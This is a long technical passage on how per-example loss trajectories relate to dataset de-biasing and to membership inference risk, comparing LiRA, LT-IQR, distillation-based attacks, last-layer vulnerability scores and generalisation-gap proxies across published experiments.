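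### Keeping high-loss examples on purpose

In some datasets, the examples with the highest losses are the most useful. Fazla and Hashemi describe such a case in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026). In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, so a network can classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone. A landbird in front of water then has a high loss even though its label is correct.

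They prove for a simplified two-class model that this happens early in training whenever

β(s) · (2α − 1) > β(c)

where α is the share of images with the usual background, and β(s) and β(c) are the strengths of the background signal and the bird signal. During that period, expected margins are positive for images with the usual background and negative for the others. The corresponding losses are below 0.693 for the first group and above it for the second, however easy the bird itself is to recognise. A mislabelled image would look the same.

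Fazla and Hashemi therefore use two networks to give each image two cumulative losses. The first network is meant to learn only the background. After every epoch, they set each image's weight to exp(−loss / median loss), so an image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37 and one with five times the median gets 0.007. This makes the network concentrate more and more on the images that the background already explains. They then freeze the first network and train the second with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its own logits. When the background predicts the label, the combined loss is already small, so the second network has to learn mainly from the birds.

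To choose a small training set, they cluster the images by their loss trajectories under the first network, giving more weight to images with a high average loss. They keep the high-loss cluster, or a random part of it if it is too large, and fill the remaining places from the other cluster according to the second network's losses. They then train an ordinary classifier on the chosen 10% of the data. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of class and background (or its equivalent) where accuracy is lowest. Selection by loss is represented by EL2N, which gives nearly the same ranking.

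| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| 10% with the lowest EL2N | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| 10% chosen with two cumulative losses | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Keeping only low-loss images gave the worst result on the first two datasets and did worse than a random choice on all four. This is the basic method of co-teaching and its successors, though keeping only a tenth of the data is a far harsher cut than anyone would make to remove label errors, and on coloured MNIST even a random tenth was nearly useless. Still, the effect is in the direction the objection predicts. Keeping only high-loss images worked on Waterbirds but failed badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, so reversing the rule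 does not work in general.

The gain came with a drop in overall accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy over all test images fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, partly because the classifier could no longer rely on the background in images where it matched the type of bird.

The method also assumes that the labels are correct. If a landbird pictured on land is mislabelled "waterbird", its label conflicts with the background, just as the correct label does for a real waterbird on land. The first network would give the mislabelled example a high loss, placing it in the high-loss cluster, and nothing in the selection step would exclude it.

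## Do loss trajectories show which training examples are open to membership inference?

Loss trajectories are a good way to find the training examples most open to membership inference. In the main test on CIFAR-10, 92% of the 250 images with the highest LT-IQR were images that LiRA, an attack that needs far more compute, could confidently identify as members. The final loss is a much worse signal, because a low loss can mean either that an example is easy or that the network has memorised it.

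### Why one low loss is ambiguous

A network might have a loss of 0.002 on an ordinary photograph of a frog and the same loss on the only orange frog in its training set. It would have classified the ordinary frog confidently without training on it, so the low loss is no evidence of membership. It would probably have had a high loss on the orange frog if it hadn't trained on it. Moderately high losses are ambiguous too. A loss of 1 could belong to an average non-member, or to a very hard member on which other networks would have a loss of 5.

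In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the losses on each image with and without it in the training set. Some images had low losses either way, while others had high losses when absent and very low losses when present. Some kept a fairly high loss even in networks trained on them, and these were not always the images that had the highest losses in networks not trained on them.

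The loss threshold test ignores these differences and calls an example a member if its loss is below a fixed value. The test goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* measures an attack by its true positive rate (the share of members it calls members) minus its false positive rate (the share of non-members it calls members). Its simplest attack guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B, where B is the largest possible loss. The difference between this attack's two rates is exactly the generalisation gap divided by B. Cross-entropy has no largest value, so this attack does not apply to it directly. A second attack compares how likely the observed error would be for a member and for a non-member. For regression with normally distributed errors that are larger on non-members, this amounts to a cut-off on the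 size of the error. Later papers apply such a cut-off to the cross-entropy loss.

Carlini and colleagues tried the test on a residual network with 92% test accuracy, trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Given equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses were members, though the test should be most reliable there. None of the 1% with the highest losses were members. Since the network fitted almost all of its training images, a high loss is good evidence that an image was not among them, while a very low loss mostly shows that the image is easy to classify.

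"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" argues that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge membership inference attacks. An attack that correctly identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right 50.05% of the time. An attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everybody can have the same accuracy, but only the first attack threatens anyone's privacy. The paper therefore reports the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the loss threshold test identified none of the members.

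### How LiRA works

LiRA works in five steps:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of the available data, so that half of them have trained on any given example.
2. Take the probability p that each reference model gives to the example's label, and convert it to φ = ln[p/(1 − p)].
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values of φ from the models that trained on the example, and another to the values from the models that did not.
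4. Compute φ for the model under attack, and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second.
5. Call the example a member if this ratio is above a threshold, set so that only 0.1% of non-members, for instance, exceed it.

The conversion in the second step makes the normal distributions fit better, because φ is roughly bell-shaped, whereas probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and losses cluster near zero with a long tail. φ equals −ln[exp(loss) − 1]. With two classes this is the margin, and with K classes it lies between the margin and the margin minus ln(K − 1). φ also spreads out the small values that cross-entropy squeezes together, so losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 become 4.6 and 9.2. If the two distributions are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on φ finds more members at the same false positive rate.

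The table shows how LiRA resolves the ambiguity for two invented images with the same loss.

| | Ordinary frog | Orange frog |
|---|---|---|
| φ in models that trained on it, mean and standard deviation | 6.5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| φ in models that did not | 6, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| φ in the model under attack | 6 | 6 |
| Loss in the model under attack | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.88 | about 49,000 |

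The observed value is slightly more likely if the model never trained on the ordinary frog, but it would be extremely unlikely if the model had never trained on the orange frog.

The next table gives some of the results obtained with 256 reference models. The test in the middle row, by Watson and colleagues, takes an example's loss and subtracts the average loss of reference models that did not train on that example.

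| Test | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, true positives at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss minus average loss without the example | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The subtraction lowers average accuracy but lets an attacker identify some members with confidence. Correcting for the difficulty of a whole class did not have this effect, so the correction has to be made for each example. On CIFAR-10, if members and non-members are equally common, about 99% of the examples that LiRA flags at this threshold are members.

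The same reference models can be used for every example, but training each one takes about as much computation as training the model under attack. Carlini and colleagues also describe an "offline" version that takes less computation and uses only models trained without the example. It estimates how often such models would reach a φ at least as high as the observed one. With the same number of reference models, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower.

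### What the trajectory can replace

LiRA needs reference models mainly to measure how hard an example is for a network that has not trained on it. Pollock and colleagues argue that an example's loss trajectory contains much of this information. Before the network has memorised much, a high loss on an image suggests that networks trained without the image would also do badly on it. If the loss later drops close to zero, the network's behaviour on the image has changed a lot, and an attacker may be able to detect the change.

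To check this, Pollock and colleagues took two groups of 100 CIFAR-10 images with high losses at epoch 11 of 100. In the first group, the loss later fell almost to zero, and LiRA could confidently identify 29% of the images as members. In the second group, the loss stayed fairly high, and LiRA could confidently identify 12%. They compare both figures with an average of about 5%. On the project's website, they give this figure as 4.6% for images whose loss falls quickly and stays low. It cannot be the average over all training images in their main experiment, where LiRA identified 9.7% of them. The first group's 29% is still much higher than 9.7%, but with only 100 images, the second group's 12% is not clearly above average.

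The main experiment used a wide residual network, WRN28-2, trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images to about 91% test accuracy. Pollock and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 reference models and counted a training image as exposed if LiRA correctly identified it as a member at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then ranked the images by LT-IQR, the difference between the first and third quartiles of an image's losses during training. Recall is the share of exposed images that appear in a list drawn from this ranking. They repeated the experiment with two other networks and two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and the larger, ten-class CINIC-10.

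| Dataset and network | Images exposed | Precision of final loss, top 1% | Precision of LT-IQR, top 1% | Recall of LT-IQR, top 1% | Highest possible recall, top 1% | Precision and recall of LT-IQR, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5.4% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.39, 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN40-4 | 8.6% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.59, 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28-2 | 9.7% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.61 |
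| CIFAR-100, WRN28-2 | 23.9% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.83, 0.34 |
| CINIC-10, WRN28-2 | 12.8% | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.71, 0.55 |

Recall in the top 1% is low mostly because 250 images can include at most about a tenth of the 2,435 exposed ones. A longer list includes more exposed images but also more false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with WRN28-2, the list had to include half the training set before it contained essentially all the exposed images, and only 19% of the images on that list were exposed.

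The precision on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks, because picking images at random would already give 0.24. On CIFAR-10 with WRN28-2, random picking would give about 0.10, and LT-IQR's precision was more than nine times that. Ranking images by final loss, highest first, was about twice as precise as random picking there. Ranking them lowest first, as the loss threshold test does, was no better than random.

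### Mean loss does just as well

Pollock and colleagues compared LT-IQR with other features of the same trajectories. The table shows the precision in the top 1%, with WRN28-2.

| Feature | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT-IQR | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mean loss | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slope of a straight line through the losses | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Square root of the sum of squared losses | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
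| Fall from an early epoch to the last | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Highest single loss | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Mean loss is the cumulative sample loss divided by the number of epochs, so cumulative loss, which tracks Feldman's memorisation score, also finds exposed images about as well as LT-IQR in the published 2025 version of the study. In the first preprint, precision on CIFAR-10 was 0.61 for LT-IQR and 0.36 for mean loss, and the fall in loss did little better than final loss. The published version does not explain the change.

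The two features perform alike, possibly because all the networks in the final experiments reached more than 99% training accuracy and so left few images unfitted. Mean loss could still do worse in a network that leaves many of its training examples unfitted, because it hardly separates images that the network fits late from those it never fits, and the second kind should be less exposed to membership inference.

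Exposure and Feldman's score can disagree about an image even if one feature tracks both, because LiRA depends on how far φ moves relative to how much it varies between networks. Suppose that in a two-class problem, networks trained without image A have an average φ of 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and networks trained with it have a φ of about 5. Half of the networks trained without A misclassify it, so its memorisation score is about 0.5. But about 5% of the networks trained without A also have a φ of 5 or more, which is far too many for an attacker who accepts only 0.1% false positives.

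Suppose that for image B, φ averages about 3 in networks trained without the image and 6 in networks trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. Every network classifies B correctly, so B's memorisation score is zero. But a φ of 6 is six standard deviations above what an attacker would expect from a non-member, so LiRA would expose B, while it would usually miss A.

A trajectory from one run shows roughly how hard an example is, which affects both measures, but it does not show how much φ varies between networks. This may partly explain why agreement with LiRA is weaker outside the top of the list. Over all training images, the rank correlation between LT-IQR and LiRA's scores was between 0.50 and 0.75, and 0.62 in the main experiment. LT-IQR also gave fairly high scores to some members that LiRA scored as most likely to be non-members. These may be hard images that this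 network fitted less closely than most networks do.

### Other attacks, and training that limits exposure

An attacker could use a method other than LiRA, so Pollock and colleagues also tested two other attacks. Attack R uses reference models trained without the example, much like offline LiRA, and RMIA also compares the example with other examples. About 93% of the images exposed to at least one of the three attacks were exposed to LiRA. When they counted an image as exposed if at least one attack identified it, the precision of LT-IQR in the top 1% was 0.93.

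For the same task, Attack R with eight reference models had a precision of 0.74, and RMIA with two had 0.96. RMIA was slightly ahead of LT-IQR in this comparison and stayed ahead in the top 3% and 5%, although it is slightly behind on the project's website. RMIA had an advantage because the list of exposed images came partly from RMIA itself, run with more reference models. Attack R overtook LT-IQR on longer lists, with a precision of 0.90 against 0.77 in the top 5%. Someone who can do a few extra training runs may therefore do better with an attack that uses few reference models than with the trajectory alone.

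Hard examples need not be exposed if training limits how much the network can learn from any one of them. DP-SGD, a method for private training, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise. With strict clipping or even modest noise, LiRA did little better than guessing. Pollock and colleagues therefore tested LT-IQR with looser clipping and no noise, allowing 1% false positives and measuring precision on the top-ranked 5% of images. At the loosest setting, LT-IQR's precision was 0.37, compared with 0.14 for the best feature taken from the finished model. With tighter clipping, these fell to 0.15 and 0.07. The reported recall implies that about 7% of the images were exposed at the loosest setting and 3.5% with tighter clipping, so LT-IQR was still several times better than chance. But most of its top-ranked images were no longer exposed. They had taken a long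 time to fit, but clipping had kept them from changing the network enough to reveal that they were in the training set.

LT-IQR ranks images but has no natural cut-off. A score of 1.5 does not mean LiRA would identify the image, and a network with no exposed images would still have a top 1%. Pollock and colleagues suggest calibrating the score with the losses of test images over the same epochs. Test images are known non-members, so those that look similar to a training image could show what its losses would have been if the network had not trained on it.

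### Approximating a trajectory from outside

LT-IQR is a tool for whoever trains the network. It is not a membership test, because anyone who has an example's training trajectory already knows that the example was in the training set. Attackers usually see only the finished model, but they can make a substitute trajectory by distillation, training a second network to imitate the first.

Yiyong Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2022. An attacker runs a set of images through the finished model, trains a new network to reproduce its output probabilities, and saves a copy of the new network after each epoch. The losses of these copies on the example being tested form the substitute trajectory. To learn to recognise members, the attacker can train a reference model on known data, distil it in the same way, and fit a classifier to the resulting trajectories. SeqMIA, an attack by Li and colleagues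 (2024), also uses distillation but tracks several measurements across the copies, not just the loss.

A distilled trajectory does not reconstruct the original one. In the original run, the loss on the orange frog fell because the network trained on that frog. The imitating network learns from the attacker's images, which probably do not include it. It can copy the finished model's general rules fairly easily but may not learn an exception that the model memorised for one image. A loss that is low in the finished model but stays high in the imitating network would therefore suggest membership. This attack needs fewer reference models than LiRA, but it requires suitable images and many queries to the model.

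### When exposure appears during training

In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly measured how vulnerable each example was to membership inference during training. They trained networks for 400 epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and ran LiRA on checkpoints saved every ten epochs. For each example, they calculated how often LiRA classified it as a member in networks that had trained on it, minus how often it did so in networks that had not. An example with a difference near 0 is safe, and one with a difference near 1 is almost always identifiable.

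On MNIST, exposure stayed close to zero for nearly all examples, while on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 it moved away from zero for many. The change was concentrated in certain periods of training. At its peak on CIFAR-10, about 13% of the examples that were safe at one measurement were highly exposed at the next. Exposure changed most for hard examples, whose losses stayed high while those of other examples quickly fell. Exposure was also greater for examples the network took longer to learn, but it had almost no correlation with the length of an example's gradient. These results support the idea behind LT-IQR with a different kind of measurement.

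Chen and colleagues also asked how early one could tell which examples would end up exposed. At each point, they flagged the examples whose exposure had changed most so far. By epoch 150, this had identified more than 70% of the examples that were exposed at the end, which they take as evidence that the outcome is largely settled early. However, epoch 150 is over a third of the way through a very long run, and the 70% figure doesn't show how many safe examples the method would also flag. The measurements are also noisy. With 20 reference models, each of an example's two rates comes from about ten networks, so the difference between them can easily be off by 0.2. Adding up the absolute changes between measurements counts some of that noise as change in exposure.

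In the shorter runs by Pollock and colleagues, loss trajectories separated the examples only after a good part of training. When they computed LT-IQR from only the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs, most images had similar scores. Between epochs 30 and 80, most scores fell, and a minority of images with high scores began to stand out. Anyone who wanted to protect those images during training would have to act in that period, after the ranking becomes useful but before the network finishes memorising them.

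The choice of optimiser changes how many training examples become exposed to membership inference. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, at most 2.7% of safe examples became highly exposed between one measurement and the next with stochastic gradient descent, compared with at most 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimisation.

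### Estimating exposure from one finished network

Some recent methods need neither reference models nor a trajectory. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Krčo and colleagues) use training and test losses to estimate how well LiRA would work on a model as a whole. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) estimates the risk for single examples.

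Their method starts from linear regression, where one can calculate the effect of leaving out an example exactly. Let e be the model's error on an example it trained on. Without that example, the error would have been e/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for more unusual inputs. With squared error as the loss, leaving the example out therefore raises its loss by

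e² · [1/(1 − h)² − 1]

If two examples both have a training loss of 1, but one has a leverage of 0.1 and the other has a leverage of 0.5, the second is much easier for an attacker to recognise. The first example's loss would have been 1.23 if the model had not trained on it, whereas the second's would have been 4. An example is most exposed when its input is unusual and its output is also hard to predict.

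For classifiers, Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the last layer, treating everything before it as fixed. With two classes and a probability p for the example's label, the better of their two approximations in theory is

score = (1 − p)² · q / (1 − h), where h = p(1 − p) · q

Here q measures how unusual the example's last-layer features are compared with those of the other training examples. The first factor depends only on the final loss, so the formula in effect corrects the final loss for how unusual the example is.

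They trained 200 reference models for each of eight combinations of data and network, and ranked the examples by how often LiRA judged their membership correctly across those models. The definition used by Pollock and colleagues instead relies on a verdict on one trained network, which can change when the network is retrained. For the five classification settings, the table gives the percentage of LiRA's top 1% that each measure included in its own top 5%. Guessing would find 5%.

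| Data and network | Final loss | Length of gradient | Last-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7 | 36.8 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 36.8 |
| Blood cell images, new last layer on a pretrained network | 74.3 | 82.3 | 90.4 |
| Film reviews, language model retrained throughout | 28.2 | 5.3 | 28.8 |
| Film reviews, new last layer on a language model | 10.7 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

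The last-layer score beat final loss in seven of the eight settings, though the difference was too small to matter for the retrained language model. In the one exception, the training loss had hardly fallen, so the network may have learned too little to expose much. Computing the score was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the reference models. A version that used all the layers took longer and found fewer of the exposed examples. Using only the last layer still has a drawback in principle, because it leaves out whatever an example changed in the earlier layers, where Feldman and Zhang found that most memorisation happens.

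Final loss did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10 here, given how poorly it did for Pollock and colleagues. The two studies used different measures of success and different networks. A small network that has not fitted all its training images still has higher losses on the hard ones, so its final losses keep some of the information that is lost when a larger network drives every loss towards zero. The trajectory should be most useful for the larger network, since it includes the earlier losses. Dorseuil and colleagues did not include LT-IQR or mean loss in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether a trajectory finds more of the exposed examples than the last-layer score does, or different ones.

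## How much does the gap between training and test loss say about a whole model?

The generalisation gap equals the average memorisation in the training set, if memorisation means the change in an example's loss when the network trains on it. But the same average can come from heavy memorisation of a few examples or slight memorisation of all of them. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a membership attack can expose, and a network at its lowest test loss may already have memorised some of its data.

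### The gap as an average over examples

Suppose a training set S consists of n independent draws z(1), …, z(n) from one source. For each i, draw one more example z′(i) from the same source, and let S(i) be the training set in which z′(i) replaces z(i). Write L(S, z) for the loss on z of a network trained on S. That network has not seen z′(i), so its expected loss on z′(i) is the expected test loss. Averaging over i and over random training sets gives

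E[gap] = (1/n) Σ E[L(S, z′(i)) − L(S, z(i))]

Since z(i) and z′(i) are independent draws from the same source, swapping them leaves every expected value unchanged. The swap turns S into S(i), so

E[L(S, z′(i))] = E[L(S(i), z(i))]

and therefore

E[gap] = (1/n) Σ E[L(S(i), z(i)) − L(S, z(i))]

Each term is the loss on an example when a fresh one replaces it in the training set, minus the loss when it is left in. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this average the "average stability" of the training method and proves the identity with the same swap. The idea builds on *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), which defined several kinds of stability and used them to bound generalisation error.

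Feldman's score is based on removing the example from the training set instead of replacing it. If the score is measured in loss, its average is the expected test loss after training on n − 1 examples minus the expected training loss with n. With 50,000 examples, the difference between this average and the gap is negligible.

The identity holds for any training method, but only on average over training sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this average can be negative and gives no immediate guarantee for a single training set. Uniform stability is a stricter condition that limits the effect of replacing any one example. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) proves such limits for stochastic gradient descent, and they are tighter for shorter training. A small limit would rule out memorising any example, so it cannot hold for a network that has fitted even one random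 false label.

### What the average hides

Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images would each have a loss 4.0 higher if the network had not trained on them, and that training makes no difference to the rest. The gap is then

500 × 4.0 / 50,000 = 0.04

When an image's loss falls from 4.01 to 0.01, the probability of its label rises from 0.018 to 0.99, so the network may have memorised all 500 images completely. The gap would also be 0.04 if every image had a label probability of 0.99 when the network trained on it and 0.95 when it didn't. The network would then have memorised nothing in Feldman's sense, because it would predict every label correctly either way.

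The gap can also grow without the network memorising more examples, because growing margins raise the loss on test images it gets wrong. In the 4,000-epoch run by Soudry and colleagues described earlier, the loss gap rose from 0.42 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at the end. The accuracy gap, which equals the average of Feldman's scores in expectation, rose only from 8.4 to 8.9 percentage points.

### Counting the images missing from the tail

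Dodd and colleagues compare the shapes of the training and test loss distributions instead of their averages. An image classifier has low losses on most test images (the head of the distribution) and high losses on a minority (the tail). Training images come from the same source, so about the same share would be in the tail if the network had not trained on them. After training, hardly any are, because the images that would have been there have moved to the head. These are mostly the images that LiRA can identify.

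To estimate their number, Dodd and colleagues choose a loss threshold that only 0.1% of members exceed, and measure the share of non-members above it. This is the true negative rate of the loss threshold test. If training never pushes a member's loss up across the threshold, then

true negative rate = share of members that moved from tail to head + 0.001

For example, suppose 25 of 25,000 members and 3,000 of 25,000 non-members are above the threshold. If the network had not trained on the members, about 3,000 of them would have been above it too, so training has moved roughly 2,975 members, or 11.9%, below it.

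This count can distinguish between the two cases that produce a gap of 0.04. If the gap comes from the 500 memorised images, about 1% of test images would be their counterparts in the tail. If it comes from a uniform difference of 0.04, very few extra test images would cross the threshold, provided that losses already vary between images by much more than 0.04.

The loss threshold test cannot identify individual members with confidence, but here we only need it to count non-members with high losses. That count shows how many members' losses have moved, although identifying those members requires loss trajectories or reference models.

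### Two parts of LiRA's signal

To explain when the tail matters, Dodd and colleagues analyse Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts a number with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. Let "in" and "out" denote the predictions of models trained with and without an example whose true value is y. The logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio is

½ ln(σ²(out) / σ²(in)) + (y − μ(out))² / (2σ²(out)) − (y − μ(in))² / (2σ²(in))

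The first term, the variance ratio, is large if training on the example removes most of the model's uncertainty about it. The other two terms form the residual, which compares how far each prediction is from the true value.

In image classifiers, training on an image usually reduces the uncertainty a lot, and the test losses have a heavy tail. The true negative rate is then the better proxy for LiRA's success. If the training data contain many near-duplicates, one more example changes the uncertainty very little. The variance-ratio term almost vanishes, leaving a small shift in the average prediction, and the two loss distributions have similar, fairly symmetrical shapes. The AUROC of the loss as a test of membership is then the better proxy.

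To choose between the AUROC and the true negative rate, Dodd and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the members' losses and shift it so that its mean matches the non-members' average loss. They then measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between this shifted distribution and the actual non-member losses, which is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. They recommend the AUROC for distances up to 0.5 and the true negative rate above that.

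Across 83 models, including 41 trained with a privacy defence, the best version of this rule had a typical error of 0.060, compared with 0.074 for always using the true negative rate and 0.078 for always using the AUROC. The rule is imperfect even for ordinary image classifiers, because their distances ranged from 0.35 to 0.89 and the recommended cut-off assigns at least one of them to the AUROC.

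### How well the proxies predict LiRA

The main test used 37 image classifiers, covering ten architectures and four datasets from MNIST to CIFAR-100. Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA with 64 reference models against each classifier, then fitted a straight line to predict LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% from each proxy. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in that true positive rate that the line explains, and the error is the root-mean-square error of the line's predictions.

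| Predictor of LiRA's true positive rate | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True negative rate of the loss threshold test | 0.944 | 0.036 |
| RMIA with two reference models | 0.909 | 0.046 |
| AUROC of the loss | 0.802 | 0.068 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.681 | 0.086 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.562 | 0.101 |

The figure of 0.036 comes from the latest preprint, while the ICML 2026 abstract by Dodd and colleagues gives 0.03 for nine architectures and the same number of datasets. The AUROC predicted LiRA's true positive rate with an error of 0.018 for five GPT-2 language models of different sizes, where training barely changes the uncertainty about a single text.

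The loss gap did worst of the five measures. It depends on how high the losses in the tail are, while the true negative rate counts each non-member above the threshold once, however high its loss. The loss gap also includes small changes on easy images, which matter little to an attacker who accepts only 0.1% false positives.

An error of 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, is large for a network in which LiRA identifies only 5% or 10% of the members. The proxy is more reliable for comparing models trained on the same data. Within each dataset, its rank correlation with LiRA's true positive rate was between 0.91 and 0.95. When the researchers fitted the line on three datasets and predicted the fourth, the error rose to 0.064, partly because CIFAR-100 lies well above the range of the others.

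The slope of the line also depends on the attack. LiRA identifies more of the moved images when it has more reference models. A fit to results with 8 to 64 reference models predicts a slope of 0.875 with 256. In the example above, LiRA would then identify about 10.5% of the members. The theory does not explain why the slope is similar across architectures and datasets, and Dodd and colleagues present that similarity as an empirical finding.

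The proxy needs only one pass over the training and test images, which took a median of three seconds. Training LiRA's reference models took a median of 20.6 hours on one graphics processor.

### Accuracy gaps and loss ratios

The accuracy gap looks fairly useful in the table, probably in part because the datasets differ. CIFAR-100 has both a much larger accuracy gap and many more exposed images than MNIST. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, instead trained 44 fully connected networks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a table of numerical data called Volkert, varying the network size, learning rate and weight decay.

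Within each dataset, the accuracy gap correlated with LiRA's AUROC, which reflects the attack's average success over all examples (rank correlation 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on Volkert). Its correlations with LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate were 0.04 and −0.34, respectively. An average gap can therefore track an attack's average success while giving almost no information about how many members the attack identifies with confidence.

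*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by Jebreel and colleagues, proposes dividing the test loss by the training loss. The baseline networks largely followed the original LiRA experiments. Regularised versions used measures such as stronger augmentation, more dropout and more weight decay. For transfer learning, the researchers further trained a network pretrained on ImageNet, also with strong regularisation. The last column gives LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives, using 256 reference models.

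| Data and training | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Loss ratio | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 6.3 | 0.224 | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 4.7 | 0.118 | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 1.7 | 0.044 | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 27.5 | 1.097 | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 11.5 | 0.403 | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 9.2 | 0.284 | 1.84 | 2.4% |
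| Traffic signs, baseline | 0.6 | 0.017 | 1.37 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, transfer learning | 0.4 | 0.003 | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| Shopping records, baseline | 4.8 | 0.077 | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Shopping records, regularised | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1.22 | 0.8% |

The CIFAR-10 baseline has a modest accuracy gap of 6.3 points, but its test loss of 0.227 is 71 times its training loss of 0.0032. Regularisation reduced the accuracy gap by about a quarter and the number of identified members by almost three quarters. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%, and transfer learning raised it to 97.0%. The regularised network had a higher test loss than the baseline, at 0.254, so a lower test loss does not imply less exposure.

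Jebreel and colleagues report that LiRA's success rises steadily with the loss ratio across 41 configurations. The relationship is loose between datasets. The shopping-records baseline has a lower ratio than the regularised CIFAR-10 network, yet LiRA identified a larger share of the baseline's members. Over the ten rows of the table, the last column has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the loss ratio, 0.84 with the loss gap and 0.87 with the accuracy gap. These ten results give no reason to prefer the ratio when comparing models trained on different data.

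Their further experiments on CIFAR-10 alone provide better evidence for the ratio of test to training loss. Two networks had almost equal loss gaps, 0.198 and 0.197, but their ratios were 26.1 and 9.2, and LiRA identified 5.9% and 4.2% of their training examples, respectively. When the training loss is close to zero, though, the ratio can change greatly with little effect on the attack. Adding rotated images reduced the ratio from 714 to 239, but LiRA's true positive rate only fell from 8.5% to 8.0%. A ratio near 1 can also mean that a network has hardly learned anything, as with extreme weight decay, which gave a ratio of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 18.9%.

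The reported attack rates also somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because they assume a threshold set with the target network's own scores, whereas a real attacker would have to use reference models. Jebreel and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, aiming for 0.001% false positives and assuming that only 1% of the candidate images were members. On average, 95% of the images that LiRA flagged in the baseline networks were members, compared with 67% in the regularised ones and 49% with transfer learning. In the last two groups, this share varied widely between networks.

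### LiRA's list changes when the network is retrained

Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole attack 12 times on regularised CIFAR-10 networks, changing only the random seed. In each run, they counted an image as flagged if LiRA identified it in at least one of the 128 networks that had trained on it. They also ranked the images by how much their typical LiRA scores differed between networks trained with and without them.

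| List of images | In both of two runs / in either (average) | In all 12 runs / in any |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% false positives | 954 / 2,142 | 367 / 4,833 |
| Flagged at 0.1% false positives | 4,239 / 8,454 | 2,748 / 18,132 |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 330 / 670 | 134 / 1,153 |
| Top 10% of the ranking | 4,157 / 5,843 | 2,633 / 7,851 |

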